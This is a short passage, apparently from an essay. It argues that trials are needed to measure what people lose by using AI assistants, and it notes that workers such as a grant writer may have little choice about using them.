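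That concession doesn't remove the need for trials, since people can't make an informed choice about a loss that no one has measured. Some adults also have little choice about using AI. If the grant writer's charity expects twice as many applications because she has an AI assistant, she can't easily decide to write them herself.
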